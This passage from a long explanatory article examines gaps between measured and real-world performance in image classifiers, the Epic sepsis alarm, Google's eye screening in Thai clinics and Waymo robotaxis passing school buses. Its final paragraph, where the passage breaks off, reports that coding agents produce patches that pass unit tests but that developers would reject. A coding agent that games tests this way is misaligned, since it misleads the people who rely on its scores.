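Fine-tuning pretrained models raised accuracy on both old and new data. On a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set and on the satellite images, the fine-tuned models lay on the same line as models trained from scratch, so a fine-tuned model with 95% accuracy on the old data did about as well on the new data as any other model at 95%. On the camera-trap images, pretraining changed the relation between the two accuracies. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's photographs, taken from many viewpoints, help a model handle unfamiliar camera angles. This would not help with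 satellite images, which are all taken from above.

Zero-shot models narrowed the gap more clearly. ImageNet models never trained on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy between the old and new CIFAR-10 test sets, which suggests that part of the usual drop comes from learning the original dataset's peculiarities. They still lost some accuracy, so the new images were probably harder for them too. Two versions of CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on images paired with text, lay only slightly above the trend line for ordinary models.

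A smaller gap is not always an improvement. If the model that falls from 98% to about 95% answered half of the ten-class questions at random, its accuracy would be 54% on the old images and about 52% on the new ones. The gap would shrink from about three points to less than two, and the model would lie far above the line, which predicts 36% on the new images for a model at 54% on the old ones, even though it would be much worse on both sets.

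These experiments do not show how large the gap is for the multimodal models of 2026, which take both images and text. It is also harder to know which data are new to a model trained on much of the public web. The replacement ImageNet images came from Flickr, and the finished test set has been public since 2019, so a current model may have trained on some of them. Repeating the 2019 experiment fairly would require images taken after the model's training data were collected, and enough votes per image to avoid the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found.

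## A sepsis alarm and an eye-screening system in hospitals and clinics

The image experiments kept the task fixed and changed only the pictures. When a hospital installs a predictive model, the definition of the disease and the time when data arrive may also differ from those in development, and staff have to act on the result. A sepsis alarm in American hospitals and an eye-disease screening program in Thai clinics both had problems in use, for largely different reasons.

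### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis occurs when the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff before sepsis begins. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The first version is a logistic regression, which multiplies each item in a patient's record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The items include antibiotics the patient has received. The software updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. According to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score is meant to be the patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Each hospital chooses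 the score at which the software alerts staff. Epic suggests a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Michigan was not one of them, so its data could be used for external validation, which measures a model's performance on data from a site or period not used in its development. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) analysed 38,455 stays there between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours.

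Wong, Otles and colleagues report the number of stays, sepsis cases, alerts and missed cases. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The usual measures of a medical alarm come from different rows and columns:

- Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert: 843 / 2,552 = 33%.
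- Specificity is the share of stays without sepsis that did not: 29,775 / 35,903 = 83%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were right: 843 / 6,971 = 12%. Staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.
- Accuracy is the share of all stays that the alarm classified correctly: (843 + 29,775) / 38,455 = 80%.

Accuracy is the least useful of the four measures here, because an alarm that never went off would be 93% accurate. A fairer comparison is with an alarm that flags 18% of patients at random, the same share the Epic model flagged. The model did better than that, but not by much. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases instead of 18%, and 12% of its alerts were right instead of about 7%.

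Unlike these figures, the area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counted as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the software reported only "alert" or "no alert", the patient with sepsis would rank higher in 33% × 83% = 27% of pairs, and 61% of pairs would be ties. The AUC would be 0.27 + 0.61 / 2 ≈ 0.58. Wong, Otles and colleagues measured 0.63 using the full scores. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

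### Two definitions of sepsis

Part of the gap arises because Epic and the Michigan study defined sepsis differently, with Epic relying on billing codes. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone were imprecise and did not match what matters to patients. A hospital generally bills for sepsis when someone has diagnosed it, so the codes leave out cases that nobody recognised. They are also a poor guide to when sepsis began, which matters because an alarm is only useful if it goes off early. The 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore measure performance on somewhat different tasks as well as different patients, and the Michigan study does not separate the effects of these two differences.

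Epic addressed other points in its replies. As the company said, each hospital must choose its own threshold and accept either more missed cases or more false alarms, but this choice does not change the AUC. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic answered the complaint that the model was secret by saying its customers' administrators could see the formula and inputs. Epic also told TechTarget that clinicians recognise many septic patients without the model, which is meant to find the harder cases.

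The published counts allow a rough check of this last claim. Wong, Otles and colleagues called antibiotics timely if a patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The alarm flagged 183 septic patients whose antibiotics were not timely. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 60% of the 1,709 septic patients it missed received timely antibiotics, so about 684 did not. The alarm therefore flagged 21% of the roughly 867 patients who were treated late, compared with 18% of all patients. Late treatment can have causes other than a missed diagnosis, but on this evidence the alarm was hardly better than chance at finding the patients who most needed it.

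A study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters found that the score performed worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and at those where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). This may be because many patients at these hospitals have abnormal test results and high scores without having sepsis.

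### Predicting sepsis or following the doctors

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, often before the patient meets the formal criteria. These orders go into the patient's record, and some of them are used to calculate the score. The score can therefore rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer.

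Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the score's performance depended on it. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They gave each stay its highest score up to a cutoff, then moved the cutoff earlier. The earliest cutoff was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which doctors use to judge how severe an infection is).

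| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row covers the same model, hospital and patients. Using all the scores gives an AUC of 0.87, but many of those scores were calculated after the patient had developed sepsis. In the last row, 5% of alerts were correct, and 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, so an alert gave staff almost no information about a patient's risk.

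Leakage from doctors' orders may not fully explain the drop in the Epic model's AUC, because records contain less information early in a stay, which makes any prediction harder. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell between the last two cutoffs, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model lost 0.15 and the simple model 0.09, so leakage may account for less than half of the Epic model's drop.

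Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered both models' AUCs. Half of the septic patients met the sepsis criteria within five hours of admission, and their first orders usually came even earlier. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the analysis counted their whole stays, as it appears to have done, they had many more chances to reach a high score. Suppose the scores were pure noise, with 20 readings for a septic patient and 60 for a patient without sepsis. Each of the 80 readings would be equally likely to be the highest, so the septic patient would have the highest reading only a quarter of the time, and the AUC would be 0.25. Real scores change slowly from one reading to the next, which makes the effect much smaller, but it could help explain an AUC below 0.5.

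The earliest cutoff is also strict. A doctor who orders a lactate test may not yet have decided to treat, so an alert at that point could still speed up the antibiotics. When Kamran and colleagues instead used the first order for antibiotics or fluids as the cutoff, the AUC was 0.55, slightly better than chance but still too low to be of much use.

None of these analyses measures whether patients did better. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that Epic responded to the 2024 results by pointing to hospitals that had published improvements in patient outcomes. At one hospital, mortality among patients who had a score of at least 5 and had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9% after staff began using the score. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care could have contributed to the fall. Kamran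 and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the score did not shorten the time to antibiotics. A weak alarm could still help if it made staff check patients more often, but showing this convincingly would take a randomised trial.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and each hospital adjusts it using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

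In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using data collected right after each one installed it. At each site they chose the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
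| AUC before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Michigan's AUC is just below the range of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and the other three are within or above it. All four barely fall when the test ends at the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. On the same patients, the first version's AUCs were between 0.65 and 0.84. The improvement looks real, but the comparison probably favours the second version. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second version was trained on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, and Wong, Currey and colleagues used the same definition to judge both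 versions.

The thresholds varied widely. At a hospital in Michigan, a threshold of 14 catches 60% of cases, so using Emory's threshold of 37 there would miss far more than 40%. A hospital therefore cannot rely on another hospital's good results to set its own alarm threshold, even when both use the same software.

The last row of the table also affects the sensitivity. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the team left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. The alarm could not have warned anyone about them. If they count as missed cases, the sensitivity falls to 42% at Michigan (60% of the remaining 70%) and 54% at Emory.

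The second version also produces many false alarms. Staff would have to respond to four to eight alerts for each true one over a whole stay, and to 21 to 35 to catch a case that begins within the next 12 hours. The numbers differ because an alert three days before sepsis counts as correct for the stay but does little to help a nurse judge the patient's risk tonight. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the revised model when each stay counted once, but only 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. Silencing repeated alerts for eight hours reduces their number but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

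### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retina specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes at check-ups and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that can take up to ten weeks, according to Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*. Google developed a deep-learning system that could grade the photographs during the visit. The company said it was more than 90% accurate, or about as good as a specialist.

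The system had already done well on Thai patients. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) compared its grades with those of human graders on photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. A panel of international specialists provided the reference answers. This was an external validation on the right population, but all 25,326 photographs were "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge. A clinic also has to deal with patients whose photographs come out badly.

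Suppose a system grades 95% of clear photographs correctly, and 80% of the photographs from a clinic are clear enough for it to grade. Then only 76% of patients (0.80 × 95%) go home with a correct result. The patients whose photographs are not clear enough may also differ from those in the test. A cataract, for example, can blur a photograph, and people with cataracts tend to be older and may have had diabetes for longer.

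For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), Google researchers watched the system in use at eleven clinics and interviewed the nurses. The fieldwork took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Before the system arrived, nurses made a first assessment of each photograph and an ophthalmologist then reviewed it. Beede and colleagues report that some nurses were better at assessing the photographs than others, though most felt able to recognise when retinopathy was present.

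Many of the problems arose before the system graded anything. A pupil widens in the dark, which lets the camera photograph more of the retina, but not every clinic had a room that staff could darken. The system rejected photographs that were too dark or blurred, which was a sensible precaution against wrong grades but left the nurse without a result for the patient. The software also ran on remote computers, so a slow internet connection kept patients waiting.

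A rejected photograph could mean a trip to a specialist at another site on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. That is a considerable burden for someone who has no car or would lose a day's pay. A referral "to be safe" does not reduce the system's measured accuracy, but a patient who cannot make the journey may not be examined at all.

Beede and colleagues designed their study to describe the clinics, not to measure the system's accuracy, and eleven clinics are too few to estimate how common each problem was across Thailand. Their results are therefore compatible with those of *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study that Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published in 2022. In that study, the system screened patients in the national programme during their clinic visits, and retina specialists separately reviewed the photographs.

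| | System | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| Negative predictive value | 95.5% | 92.4% |

Only the difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.024). Among 1,000 patients, 160 of whom have sight-threatening disease, the system would miss about 14 cases and the specialists about 24. Each would wrongly flag about 38 healthy patients. The system would also give results weeks earlier.

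The predictive values do not quite fit the study's other figures. Given the system's sensitivity and specificity, a positive predictive value of 79.2% implies that about 16% of patients had the disease. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who did not have the disease, should then be about 98%, but the study reports 95.5%. The study may have calculated the predictive values on a different mix of patients, so they are a poor basis for predicting results at another clinic.

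Good accuracy in the prospective study does not show that the problems from the fieldwork had gone away, because a system can grade a photograph correctly in a clinic where the queue is long and few patients can reach the hospital. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues conclude that anyone introducing such a system on a large scale must take workflows and local conditions into account. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, likewise says the expected benefits depend on fitting the system properly into clinical practice.

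### Which tests would find which problems

External validation on stored records costs little compared with a trial, and *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021) uses the Michigan study to argue for its importance. Such validation could have found most of the sepsis model's problems before hospitals switched the alarm on, but few of the problems that arose in the Thai clinics.

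| Cause of the gap | Example | Can stored data reveal it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | The sepsis score does worse in hospitals with sicker patients | Yes, with records from the hospital that will use the model |
| Outcome definition | Billing codes and clinical criteria identify different cases | Yes, if the records allow the tester to apply both definitions |
| Timing of inputs | The score rises after a doctor orders tests | Yes, if each entry has a reliable time and the tester chooses the right cutoff |
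| Image quality | A bright room leads to a dark photograph of the retina | Only if the collection includes the bad photographs |
| Workflow | An upload holds up the queue, or a patient cannot travel to a specialist | Rarely; someone has to watch the clinic or follow the patients |

Stored data can reveal some problems, but only if the tester looks for them. The Michigan records held the time of every order in 2021, but it took another study to compare the scores with those times. The choice of outcome can also hide a problem. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alarm that always went off two hours before the patient met that definition would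 do very well in a validation study that used it as the outcome, but would come, on average, five hours after these clinicians wanted to begin treatment.

On-site observation has the opposite weakness. Someone who spends a day in a clinic will soon notice a slow upload, but will probably not see that the system misses 9% of serious cases, because a patient whose case is missed looks healthy until someone re-examines the eye.

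### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called a shadow trial, a hospital runs a model on its current patients but hides the results from staff. The hospital records each prediction as it is made and later compares it with what happened to the patient. The model uses the data available at that moment, when some laboratory results may be late and some entries missing. Someone may have corrected these problems by the time a researcher downloads the records. For the revised sepsis model, a silent trial would show how many patients have no blood count in the first hour, without putting anyone at risk.

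Hiding the results also keeps the model from influencing the outcome it predicts. The Sepsis-3 definition counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics. Suppose a live alarm flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would meet the definition without any alert. If the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for ten more whose organs are already failing for some other reason, 30 now count as having sepsis. The alarm appears to be right 30% of the time instead of 20%, although its predictions are no better. Alerts could also make the alarm look worse. If prompt treatment stopped five of the original 20 from developing organ failure, their alerts would count as false alarms even though treatment had worked.

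Wong, Currey and colleagues faced this problem because their sites were already using the revised model to alert staff. They checked that the rate of sepsis had not changed after installation, which suggests that any effect was small. Once the new version took over, the old one kept running silently, so only one model could influence the staff. The team considered a silent trial of both versions ideal but not feasible, because the hospitals depended on the alarms for patient care. The best time for a silent trial is therefore before a hospital starts using any such alarm.

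A silent trial of the eye system would have to include the nurses' work with the camera. If nurses took photographs as usual and the software graded them in the background, the hospital would learn how many photographs the software rejected and how long the uploads took. But nurses who never see a rejection have no reason to retake the picture, so the trial could overestimate the number of patients left without a result. Finding out whether patients would act on a referral, or whether staff would start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong, requires a trial in which people see and use the results.

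### The US regulator and performance in use

A model that passes all these tests can still get worse as patients, equipment and treatments change. On 30 September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked how developers and hospitals measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use. Its advisory committee on digital health had discussed the subject in November 2024, according to the announcement.

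Mondaq's *FDA seeks input on real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices* (2025) lists the topics for comment, including performance measures, data sources, how people interact with the devices, and what should trigger a reassessment. Comments were due by 1 December 2025. The FDA's *Request for Public Comment* (2025) states that it does not set out proposed or final regulatory expectations, so it imposed no new duty to monitor devices.

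One approach the FDA asked about is monitoring changes in a device's inputs and outputs, which has the advantage of not requiring a diagnosis to compare with each prediction. The sepsis alarm shows how hard such changes can be to interpret. Michigan Medicine reports that when COVID-19 arrived, alerts rose sharply across 24 hospitals even though they had fewer patients. A monitor that counted alerts would have detected the change immediately. But Kamran and colleagues cite evidence that the score ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as other patients. The extra alerts gave staff much more work, but did not mean that the model had become worse at identifying who was at risk.

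## Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By its own figures, these taxis have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In the autumn of 2025, they repeatedly and illegally drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, with red lights flashing and stop signs extended. The taxis hit nobody, so the violations did not appear in the crash figures.

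### From the Atlanta video to the recall

In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta aired a video of a Waymo car going around a school bus. The video led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to open a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached from a side street on the bus's right and stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove past the stop arm on the bus's left side. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

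According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo said the car could not detect the bus's lights or stop sign from where it was. This may explain why the car set off, but the stop arm should have come into view as the car turned down the left side of the bus.

In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, the Austin Independent School District counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

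Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a feature that keeps its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. The feature had been in the software for some time without causing trouble, but a release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet by mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

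The first case that Waymo attributes to this defect happened on 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident. The recall report gives no location and describes a car that slowed to 5 mph before driving on, so it is unclear whether the two are the same event. Waymo identified the defect in October and installed new software on every car between 5 and 17 November, so the recall formally recorded a change it had already made.

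### Violations after the update

Five of Austin's 19 incidents came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that it had updated its software. They are weak evidence that the update failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. Later incidents are stronger evidence. On 1 December, a car passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

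Early that month, the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for tests. Waymo brought two cars to the four-hour session, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's transport director as saying that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations in all.

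*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo described the session as collecting data on light patterns and conditions. Such data could help the software recognise a bus's signals, but would be much less useful for finding the defect described in the recall, which could make a car drive on after it had correctly stopped.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot enforce safety rules, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident on 12 January. An empty Waymo car travelling towards a school bus on an undivided road was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car's software sent the question "is this a school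 bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who advises the cars from a distance. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, including the Waymo car.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates this account in its headline, because as of September 2026 the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. The assistant gave the wrong answer just before the car moved, but the cause may also include whatever made the software uncertain about the signals, the video the assistant relied on, or a design that let the car proceed on a single answer.

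In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the recall had fixed the problem. Opening the query does not mean that NHTSA found the update had failed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

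Most of the school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after Waymo's software fix, but the agency keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If the total includes most of the 19 incidents that Austin had reported by 20 November, a similar number or more must have followed the fix, but Austin had reported only five more by mid-January. Some incidents probably have causes other than the recalled defect. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 to January 2026, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026), and any before the August release cannot be due to that release.

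### The rule as a property over time

The school-bus rule requires a car to stop and stay stopped while a bus ahead shows its stop signals. The loan rule compared two decisions, but a single drive can violate this one, so it is a 1-safety property. A tester still has to check the whole drive, not just one moment.

Let B be true whenever a stopped bus ahead has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and let S be true whenever the car is stationary. The rule has two parts:

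1. If B becomes true while the car still has room to brake, the car stops before it reaches the bus.
2. Whenever B and S are both true, S stays true until B becomes false.

In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, the second part is

G((B ∧ S) → (S W ¬B)),

where G means "at every moment" and S W ¬B means that S holds until B is false, or forever if B never becomes false.

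Suppose a bus's lights flash for 35 seconds, and a car stops after four seconds and drives off after 21. A test that checks only whether the car is stopped at ten seconds would pass it, although the car broke the second part of the rule by leaving while the lights were still flashing. A test that ends once the car has stopped could miss the defect in Waymo's recall in the same way.

The first part includes a braking condition because a car cannot stop instantly. The speed limit is 35 mph on the street where the January incident happened. Braking from that speed at 4 m/s² takes about 31 metres, so a test in which the lights come on 20 metres ahead cannot fairly require the car to stop in time.

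A car that stopped for a bus and never moved again would satisfy both parts. The tester needs another property, for example that the car moves off within ten seconds of the signals ending if the road is clear. Waymo's feature for not holding up buses was also meant to keep traffic moving. Separate tests of that feature and of stopping for school buses could pass even if the two conflicted, so the tester also needs scenarios in which a car has to stay stopped while it appears to block the bus.

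The rule also depends on when B begins and ends. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo about cars that passed a bus while it was preparing to load or unload, for instance as its stop arm began to extend, and about cars that passed as it was finishing. A car could do either and still obey the rule above.

### Inputs for a generator

Waymo has published little about its internal tests, so the following table illustrates what a generator for a driving simulator would have to vary, not what Waymo tested or left out.

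| What varies | Values to generate | Related case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approach | From behind, oncoming, from a side street | A side street in Atlanta |
| Lanes | Number of lanes, divided or undivided road, the car's own lane | Two through-lanes each way on 12 January |
| View of the signals | Clear, partly hidden, hidden until the car moves | Waymo's explanation for Atlanta |
| Signal timing | On before or after the car stops, for seconds or minutes | Nearly a minute on 1 December |
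| Position relative to the bus | Clear of its path, or apparently blocking it | The defect in the recall |
| Other traffic | Every vehicle waits, or some pass the bus | Five other vehicles on 12 January |
| Remote advice | None, late, correct, wrong | "No" on 12 January |

The generator should start every test near a stopped bus, because random simulated drives would seldom include one. If a test fails, the tool can simplify the scenario by removing other cars, shortening the wait or clearing the view. For the recalled defect, this might leave one car, one bus and a position that makes the software calculate that the car is in the way. A developer would then know to check the feature for priority vehicles rather than the recognition of flashing lights.

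The simulator controls the bus's signals, so it can detect when a car breaks the rule. On a real road, the car's own records may not be enough to show whether it broke the rule. On 12 January, a monitor that relied on the assistant's answer would have recorded the signals as off and counted the pass as legal. Cameras on the bus provided an independent test oracle.

In a simulator, a tester can also deliberately give the car wrong advice and check whether the car follows it, but this doesn't show how often assistants make the mistake. To measure that, the tester would have to give real assistants real video and the usual amount of time to answer. Having the software ignore their advice would not fully solve the problem, because a car that mistook a parked bus for one loading children might then wait indefinitely.

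### What mileage can demonstrate

Waymo's overall safety record looks strong. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that, as of December 2025, the company claimed its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. It adds that two independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven more than 200 million miles in total by late 2026, even without further growth.

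In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how many miles such comparisons need. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, driverless cars would need about 3 / (1.09 per 100 million) = 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was lower. At two million miles a week, that would take more than two and a half years.

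If deaths occur, estimating the rate takes much longer. With k deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 / √k of the estimated rate, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 85 years at the same pace. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes far fewer miles, and Waymo's figures may well show a real advantage.

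But even a reliable total can hide a problem in one situation. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over a certain distance, one of them beside a stopped school bus. Over the same distance, driverless cars have three serious crashes beside stopped school buses and about eight elsewhere, 92% fewer than the human drivers' 99. Their total of about 11 is 89% lower than the human total, even though they crash three times as often beside stopped school buses.

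For school buses, testers should count encounters instead of miles. About 3,000 independent encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, so the fleet could reach that number quickly. But Waymo did not specify in that statement how many of the buses had their signals on. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus.

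Robotaxis also have to handle many uncommon situations besides stopped school buses. In 2026, Waymo also issued recalls because its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads and through closed construction zones on freeways. In both cases, it restricted where or when its cars could drive while it worked on a remedy, a step it had refused to take during school hours in Austin. If Waymo's crash figures are right, such restrictions could also lead to some additional crashes, because human drivers would presumably make some of the journeys instead.

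### Compliance records and comparisons with people

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the company was confident its safety performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers". He also pointed out that none of the incidents involved a collision. But 24 passes without a collision show only that the chance of a collision per pass is below about 12%, at 95% confidence. According to Waymo's recall report, its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the report does not give the rates.

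The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and they record human drivers as well as Waymo's cars, which allows a rough comparison. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the cameras were installed. Over about 36 school weeks, that is about 190 a week, compared with 1.5 for Waymo in the autumn of 2025. Waymo's cars therefore accounted for about one in 130 illegal passes. If they made up less than one in 130 of the vehicles that encountered stopped buses, they broke the rule more often per encounter than human drivers did. Unless that share is known, the counts aren't enough to confirm or refute Peña's claim.

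Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, make a general argument about such records. Data that a company or regulator collects to monitor compliance do not automatically measure how capable a system is, especially in comparison with another. They describe four ways in which the two can come apart, all of which apply here:

- The recorded event may not represent the capability. A citation requires an authority to issue one, and Waymo's first known case of the defect did not lead to one. "No citations since March" is therefore weaker than "no violations since March", and schools were also closed for part of that time.
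- The number of opportunities may be unknown, as with encounters between Waymo's cars and stopped buses.
- The conditions may differ. A record from one city may not apply to another with different roads and buses.
- The process that produces the data may favour one result. A company usually has the most complete records of its own system, but also an interest in what they show.

The fourth problem also applies to the choice of human comparison. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. Blad quotes the company as saying that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison covers the reaction after the child appeared, not whether a careful driver would have been going more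 slowly outside a school. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave in such places.

Lin and colleagues offer a framework rather than new measurements, and their argument is about comparative claims. Compliance records are much better suited to finding counterexamples than to supporting such claims. One video of a car driving past an extended stop arm shows that the car broke the rule, without a mileage figure or a human benchmark. Austin's bus cameras would have to count the vehicles that stop as well as those that pass to allow a fair comparison of rates.

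## Coding agents whose patches pass the tests

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a project's files and run commands. Its benchmark score is the share of tasks on which its code passes a suite of small checks called unit tests. These benchmarks usually have no second check like Austin's bus cameras, which could show that a Waymo car had broken the rule even when the car's own records did not. Developers who have examined the results would reject many of the patches that pass, and they have also found tests that fail correct patches.

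### How SWE-bench scores a patch

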